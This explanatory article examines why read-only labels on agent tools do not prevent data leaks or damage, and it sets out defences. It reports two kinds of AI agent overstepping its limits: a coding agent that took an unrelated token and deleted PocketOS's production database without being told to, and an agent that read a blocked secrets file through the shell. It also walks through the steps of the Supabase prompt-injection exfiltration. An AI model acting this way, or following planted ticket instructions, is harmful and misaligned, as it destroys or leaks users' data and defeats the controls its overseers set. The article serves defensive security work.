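None of the three requires a state-changing tool. A tool that searches the user's email provides the first two, and one that fetches web pages provides the third. A server could truthfully label both tools read-only.

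The shop's agent has all three even without web access. It can look up orders, it reads messages from strangers, and it writes replies to them. A dishonest customer could try to get it to reply with someone else's address. The shop can prevent this by having get_order return only the logged-in customer's orders, so that the agent has no access to other customers' data.

Willison lists 17 products and features in which people reported this weakness between April 2023 and June 2025, including versions of ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The weakness is therefore common, but the list doesn't show how often thieves exploit it, because many such reports come from researchers. Vendors fixed almost all of these cases, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but they can't do this for a user who combines tools from several companies.

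Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can learn from failed ones.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, has an MCP server that lets agents query them. In July 2025, the security company General Analysis showed how an attacker could use the server to steal data. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes the scenario:

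1. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for an agent.
2. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket and follows its instructions to open a private table of access tokens for other services.
4. It copies the tokens into the ticket's conversation, where the attacker can read them.

The database had rules about which rows each user could see, but the agent logged in with a role that bypasses them. This was a demonstration, so it is not evidence that any Supabase customer lost data.

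One server supplied all three parts of the trifecta. The table compares that server with a read-only version of it, used alone and then alongside a tool that fetches web pages.

| Part of the trifecta | Server that can write | Read-only server | Read-only server and web tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Token table | Token table | Token table |
| Untrusted content | Support tickets | Support tickets | Support tickets and web pages |
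| Channel out | New message in the ticket | None from this server | Address of a fetched page |

Supabase already recommended read-only mode, and Willison agreed that it removes one part of the trifecta, because the agent can no longer send data to the attacker by writing to the database. In the same post, though, he warned of "the enormous risk involved even with a read-only MCP against your database" and urged Supabase to explain the danger more clearly. Read-only mode stops the agent from sending data out through Supabase's server, but the agent can still read the tokens and the planted text, and another tool can give it a new way to send them.

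Supabase responded to the demonstration two months later in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). In October 2025, its documentation advised users to keep manual approval on for every tool call and review the details. A developer who did so could have noticed the query for the token table, but would also have had to approve every harmless lookup. The server also wraps query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions in the data, a measure Supabase admits is "not foolproof".

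Supabase now tells users never to connect the server to production data, because it designed the server for development and testing. Following this advice keeps private data out of the agent's reach, unless the test database contains copies of real customer records.

### The PocketOS deletion

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials failed to match. It searched unrelated files and found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the database.

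Abdelwahab confirms in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It had treated the deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

The agent got the token by reading files, but it could use the token to delete the volume only because it could also send commands to Railway. The PocketOS incident shows that an agent can gain new permissions by reading, which somebody who judges a file search by its read-only label may overlook.

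The token also permitted far more than its owner realised. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes Crane as saying that the company created it for routine work on web domains and would never have stored it if it had known the token could delete production volumes. Railway offers narrower tokens, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which kind to choose.

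Railway's website holds deletions for 48 hours so that users can undo them, but at the time its API deleted data immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. However, Railway had kept other copies, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Railway's API now has the same 48-hour delay.

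An approval prompt on Railway's MCP tools would not have stopped the deletion, because the agent called the API directly. Hiding credentials from the file-reading tool may not be enough either. In a November 2025 case on Willison's list, the file tools in Google's coding product Antigravity blocked access to a file of secrets, but the agent found that it could read the file through the shell.

A better remedy is to keep powerful tokens off the machine. Railway's hosted MCP server lets the user log in through a browser, choose which projects the agent may reach and give it short-lived access without storing a token in a file. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and an old token left on the disk would still work, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

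### Lookups that cost time or money

A lookup can also do harm without an attacker. Suppose the shop has 200,000 orders and 50,000 customers, and its agent writes a SQL query that combines the two tables but leaves out the condition that matches each order to its customer. The database then pairs every order with every customer, which makes 10 billion rows. Customers trying to place orders may have to wait while the query runs.

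Some lookups also cost money. If get_order triggered a credit check costing 50p, an agent that looked up 2,000 orders to answer one question would spend £1,000. Every order would be unchanged, and the shop would probably have labelled the tool read-only.

Limits are a fairly simple remedy. The shop can stop any query that runs for more than a few seconds, as pgmcp does, and cap the number of paid lookups. Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages has a setting for the maximum number of uses. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief could do less damage with them. But a limit can also stop legitimate work, such as a long annual sales report.

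### Why risk belongs to the session

A read-only label describes one tool, but the risk of a leak depends on which other tools the agent has. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol give the example of a search_emails tool, which they consider neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

| Tools in the session | Private data | Untrusted content | Channel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_emails | Yes | Yes | No |
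| search_emails and send_email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| search_emails and fetch_page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| fetch_page | No | Yes | Yes |

With search_emails alone, an agent might read an email planted by an attacker and give the user a wrong answer, but it has no tool for sending the user's other emails to the attacker. Those emails could still leak if the client automatically loads images or links from the answer. If the user adds send_email, the attacker has another way to get the data out. Requiring approval for state-changing tools still protects the user if they read the approval prompt.

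The third combination is harder to control because both tools only read. The agent could search the user's email and put what it finds in the address of a web page it fetches, and no gate on state-changing tools would apply. search_emails is correctly labeled read-only whether the agent has it alone or with either of the other tools.

A session's tools can supply the parts of the trifecta between them, so a user can complete it by adding a tool that would be harmless in another session. The developer of a single server can't prevent this, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. The maintainers cite a demonstration that used a planted calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The client can detect the danger more easily because it has the full list of tools and a record of what the agent has already read.

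### Gating requests that leave the system

One remedy is to treat an external read like a change and check it before it runs. In Shavit's experiment, auditing get_webpage stopped some attacks but also blocked more harmless tasks. With local lookups skipping the strictest audit, it increased the share of harmless tasks blocked from 17.5% to 23.2%. The increase could be larger for a research agent, which spends much of its time fetching pages.

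Shavit also tested whether a second language model could clear false alarms. This model saw the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the content the agent had read, so planted text could reach it only through a call's arguments. With local reads exempt from the strictest audit, the model released 9 of the 41 harmless calls that the audit had flagged and none of the 242 malicious ones. A typical decision took 3.6 seconds. Shavit did not test attacks designed to fool the second model.

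OpenAI checks the exact address instead of asking the user to approve every page. A separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, builds an index of public web addresses. An address in the index probably contains no private data, so the agent can fetch the page automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that the user may see the information that would be sent and have to confirm it. This is more useful than a prompt that shows only a tool's name, because the user can recognise, for example, a customer's phone number.

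The index will not contain every harmless address. A parcel's tracking page, for example, may have an address that nobody else has requested. OpenAI worries that frequent warnings can teach people to click through them without thinking. The check protects only against data leaving in the address, so a page that passes can still contain a prompt injection.

Anthropic restricted Claude's fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or that a web search had returned, so the agent could not compose an address containing private data. But the tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched. A researcher used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer through the agent's choice of links. Even a choice between two fixed links can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. By July 2026, Anthropic had closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow such links. The agent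 now needs a search result or the user's help to open a source that an article links to.

### Tightening approvals during a session

A client can also start with loose rules and tighten them once the agent has read something an attacker could have written. Security researchers call such a session tainted. A reader of Willison's newsletter, quoted by MCP's maintainers, proposed that the client then block any action that could send data out, or require a person's approval for it. This limits what the model can do after reading planted text, though it doesn't make the model better at resisting such text.

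How often a person must approve an agent's actions depends on what triggers the stricter rules. For example, an agent might read 30 public web pages in a session that contains no private data to steal. If untrusted content alone triggered the rules, the first page would trigger them and a person would have to approve the other 29. If the rules applied only when the session also contained private data, the agent could read all 30 pages without approval.

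The support agent would meet both conditions almost immediately, since its work begins with a customer's message and an order. If it visited a courier's website three times during the 14-call support case, an employee would have to approve five calls instead of two. That seems acceptable for a shop. An agent that handles a user's email and browses the web all day would produce far more approval requests. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents already see confirmations as a hindrance and rely on sandboxes instead.

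### Cached browsing

With cached browsing, the agent reads stored copies of web pages, so its requests never reach the websites. OpenAI uses this in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for users with sensitive data. No live browsing requests leave OpenAI's controlled network in this mode, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI launched the mode for organizations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

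Limiting an agent to stored copies of web pages keeps it from leaking data through web addresses, without asking the user to judge each address, but it makes the agent much less useful. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be stale or missing, and the mode turns off deep research and agent mode. An agent that relied on stored copies could not tell a customer where a parcel is now. A stored page can also still contain planted text that leads the agent to a wrong answer.

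The mode doesn't block every way for data to get out. It leaves network access in Codex unchanged, and administrators of managed workspaces decide which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises them to consider read and write actions separately. It considers read actions in trusted apps less likely to leak data than write actions, but warns that they can still supply the sensitive data. It recommends enabling neither for apps the organization doesn't trust.

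### Proposed labels for trust and sensitivity

To tighten its rules at the right moment, a client needs information about which results are private and which are untrusted. MCP's openWorldHint covers any contact with outside entities, so it does not distinguish reading untrusted text from sending data out. A preview of the maintainers' post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a possible egressHint for tools that can send data outside the system. Both search_emails and fetch_page would still be read-only, but only fetch_page would have the egressHint label.

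GitHub and OpenAI have written a broader proposal, SEP-1913, after finding gaps in the annotations while running MCP in their own products. It would label individual results as well as tools, and includes rules for combining the labels during a session. A session's sensitivity can rise but never fall. If a yes-or-no label is true for any part of the session, it is true for the whole session, and the record of where the data came from keeps growing.

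| Call in the shop | Sensitivity of the result | Sensitivity of the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| get_refund_policy | Public | Public |
| get_order | Personal | Personal |
| get_refund_policy | Public | Personal |

After the second call, a client could require approval for external reads, and looking up the public policy again would not relax the rule. The server would only have to report that a customer wrote the delivery note, not detect an attack in it. But an untrustworthy server could still give false information about its results, as it can about its tools.

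The proposal was a draft in March 2026, and the July revision of MCP left the existing annotations unchanged. A Model Context Protocol page from July describes the proposal as of interest to both the annotations and security groups, so developers can't yet expect ordinary clients to support it. An organization that runs both the server and the client can already put its own labels in the `_meta` field, but other clients will ignore them.

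### How far read-only access limits the damage

One reply to these concerns is that a read-only agent can do no worse than leak what it can read and spend what its lookups cost. In the Supabase demonstration, an agent with write access could have deleted the tickets as well as leaked the tokens. At PocketOS, a read-only token would have left the storage volume intact.

How much data an agent can leak depends on how much it can read. If the support agent can see only one customer's orders, one customer is at risk, but a role that can read the whole table puts all 50,000 at risk. A leak can also be harder to repair than a deletion. Railway was able to restore PocketOS's data, but nobody can take back a list of home addresses once an attacker has seen it.

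The reply fails if the agent can read a credential that permits changes. The private table in the Supabase demonstration held access tokens for other services, so an attacker who obtained them might have been able to make changes in those services, even though the agent had changed nothing. The shop can rely on the limit only if it keeps such credentials out of every file and table that its agent can read.
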